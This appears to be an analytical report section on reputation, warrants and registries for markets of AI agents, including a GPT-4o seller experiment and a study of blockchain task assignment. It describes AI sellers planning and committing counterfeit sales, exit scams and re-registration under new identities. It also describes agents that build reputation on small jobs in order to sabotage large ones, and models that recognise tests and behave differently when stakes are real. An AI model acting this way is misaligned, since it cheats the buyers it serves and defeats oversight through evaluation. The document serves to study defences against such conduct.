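GPT-4o played all ten sellers and all ten buyers for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost 4 to make and sold for 8, while a low-quality one cost 2 and sold for 3. A seller could therefore earn 4 on an honest high-quality sale, or 6 by selling a low-quality product as high-quality. A warrant on a high-quality claim put 8 at stake, so a successful challenge turned the gain of 6 into a loss of 2.

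The warrant can deter lying even if buyers don't challenge every false claim. If they challenge a false claim with probability p, a lie earns 6 − 8p on average, which is less than the 4 earned by honesty once p exceeds 1/4. A challenge costs the buyer 1 and brings in 8 if it succeeds, so it is worth making whenever the buyer thinks the chance of a lie is above 1/8.

The table gives averages over five runs of each market.

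| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Low-quality products sold as high-quality | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |

Counterfeits fell from about 13% of sales to 3%. But this comparison of warrants with ratings is unfair, because sellers with terrible records sold as much as those with perfect records. Prices were fixed, and the buyers had so much money that they bought every product on offer.

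Under these conditions, the most profitable plan was to cheat on everything. A seller's budget of 18 per round would pay for nine counterfeits, which earn 54, or four good products, which earn 16. GPT-4o sellers cheated far less than that. Their instructions said that buyers had limited budgets and might not buy everything, so the sellers may have believed that ratings mattered. Their training may also have made them somewhat reluctant to cheat.

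The warrants also didn't force anyone to be honest. A seller could offer a counterfeit without a warrant and keep the full 6, because the buyers would buy it anyway. The drop in cheating shows how GPT-4o responded to the option, and a more calculating model might respond differently.

Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers about their plans before they acted. In the market with ratings only, every seller said it would take advantage of the final rounds, and 63% planned to return under a new identity. Another strategy, building trust on small sales and then cheating on large ones, was planned by 23%, and 16% planned to exploit the delay before ratings appeared. Only about 13% of sales were counterfeit, so the sellers' plans were a poor guide to how often they cheated.

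In another test, the researchers sent the sellers messages about rising fees, heavy debts or a price war. With warrants, counterfeits averaged zero per run under rising fees and one under heavy debts. In the price war they averaged 8.0, not much below the 9.8 with ratings only. Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants are weakest when pressure reduces profit margins, because honest sales then have less of an advantage over cheating.

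### Giving tasks to the agent with the best score

When agents pass work to each other, the reward for reliability is another task. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that assigns tasks through programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. The system gives each candidate a matching score based on its reputation, how well its skills fit the task, and how much work it already has. Feedback after the task changes the chosen agent's reputation and recorded skills.

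Counting workload in an agent's score helps reduce the overcrowding that Yu found among the best-rated agents, but it also helps unpopular agents win tasks. Suppose the score is 50% reputation, 30% skill and 20% free capacity. A reliable agent with the right skills, a reputation of 0.95 and half its capacity free scores 0.475 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.875. An idle agent with the same skills but a reputation of only 0.80 scores 0.90 and gets the task.

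Trust models often update reputation with a moving average. Suppose each new reputation is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent at 0.95 that ruins a task falls to 0.855. Each success then closes a tenth of the gap to 1, so eleven successes bring the agent back above 0.95. It can repeat this indefinitely, ruining one task in twelve, and each failure lowers its reputation by the same amount whether the task was a spelling check or a payment of 5,000.

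Qi and colleagues ran their system for 50 rounds with GPT-4 agents and reported high success rates, a stable distribution of earnings, and agents that came to specialise. These results are a good sign for assigning work among agents that are trying to do it, but they don't show what would happen with an agent that completes small tasks to build its reputation and then sabotages a large one.

Their registration process also shows that a verified identity can say little about the agent behind it. An agent registers a public key and lists its own skills, then later proves its identity by signing a message with the matching private key. The signature is strong evidence that the same key-holder has returned, but it doesn't show which model is running. The program rejects an address that has already registered, but the same operator can register another one.

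### Public registries for agents

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain from August 2025, would let agents carry such records from one market to another. It defines three registries. The first identifies each agent with a token that links to its description. The second stores feedback from clients, and the third stores checks by outside validators, who may, for example, rerun a task to verify the result. The contracts went live on Ethereum's main network in January 2026.

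The design makes records portable but leaves most of the problems of trust models to the readers of those records. Feedback stays attached to an identity even if the operator changes the description behind it or transfers the token to somebody else. An attacker can also create false clients to praise its own agent. The standard includes a warning about this, but readers have to decide whose feedback to count, much as TRAVOS buyers decide which witnesses to believe.

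The number of registered agents is weak evidence that such a registry works, since one operator can register thousands. Better measures would be how often clients consult the feedback before hiring, how much of it comes from real customers, and whether it predicts how agents later behave. It isn't clear that anyone has measured these.

### What does a record mean if the agent can change overnight?

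When a human seller loses customers, the same person loses the income and decides whether to ship the next parcel. With an AI agent, the operator loses the income, but the model's behaviour determines whether the job gets done. The operator can respond by changing the instructions or switching models. The promise of future business may therefore work mainly by influencing which model operators choose, as in the calculation where CoopEval's users switched to models that earned more.

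This also means an agent can keep the reputation attached to its name after its operator replaces the model that earned it. Suppose an agent has completed 980 of 1,000 jobs, for a Beta score of 0.98. Its operator then installs a cheaper model that completes only 60% of its jobs. After 100 more jobs, the score is still 0.94.

Buyers could give the old record less weight after each update. If they count it as only ten jobs, the score starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.76 after ten jobs with six successes. But this also penalises an operator that installs a better model, and resetting the score to 1/2 would penalise it more. Honest operators would then have a reason to postpone improvements or keep quiet about them.

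Hidden updates may even help, because buyers who know that a model could change at any time have a reason to keep watching it, as with the shop that may change hands without notice.

A different problem is that copies of one model can fail together. If two unrelated suppliers each fail 5% of the time, both fail at once only 0.25% of the time. If they are copies and the same kind of request makes both fail, that can rise to 5%. A buyer who spreads its orders over ten well-rated agents gets little protection if all ten run on the same model. Copies that vouch for each other also don't provide independent evidence, even when they are all honest.

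On the other hand, copies of the same model let buyers learn faster. A new account deserves more trust than an unknown one if its model has done thousands of good jobs elsewhere. But the buyer must first confirm which model the account uses, and the operator's instructions and tools can still make one copy behave quite differently from another.

Agents can escape a bad reputation by taking a new name, a familiar weakness that software makes easier to exploit. A program can open several accounts, earn ratings on small jobs in all of them at once, and keep some in reserve. Entry fees and bonds are therefore a better defence than waiting periods.

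### Records that a model earns because it recognises a test

Buyers can run an AI agent through thousands of trial jobs, far more than they could give a person. The results mean less if the model can tell trials from real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. This weakens the assumption that such models behave the same way in both settings, though it doesn't show that they will betray a customer.

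A model that behaves differently in situations that look like tests can build a misleading record, much like a seller who delivers small orders and steals large ones. Unlike the seller, the model doesn't need to plan to cheat, because the difference may be a result of its training. High stakes can be a clue that a situation is not a test, since testers seldom hand over real money or access to a working power grid.

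Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is reliable only on small jobs and a 90% chance that it is reliable on all jobs. A thousand successful small jobs would not change these probabilities, because both kinds of agent would complete them all. The buyer needs evidence from jobs where the two kinds would act differently.

Staged large orders can give a buyer evidence that an agent is reliable if they look real. Say the buyer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the agent is unreliable, and an unreliable agent would recognise half of the staged orders as tests, pass those and fail the rest. One success then lowers the buyer's estimate to about 5%, and five successes lower it to 0.3%. If an unreliable agent would recognise every staged order, successes don't lower the estimate at all.
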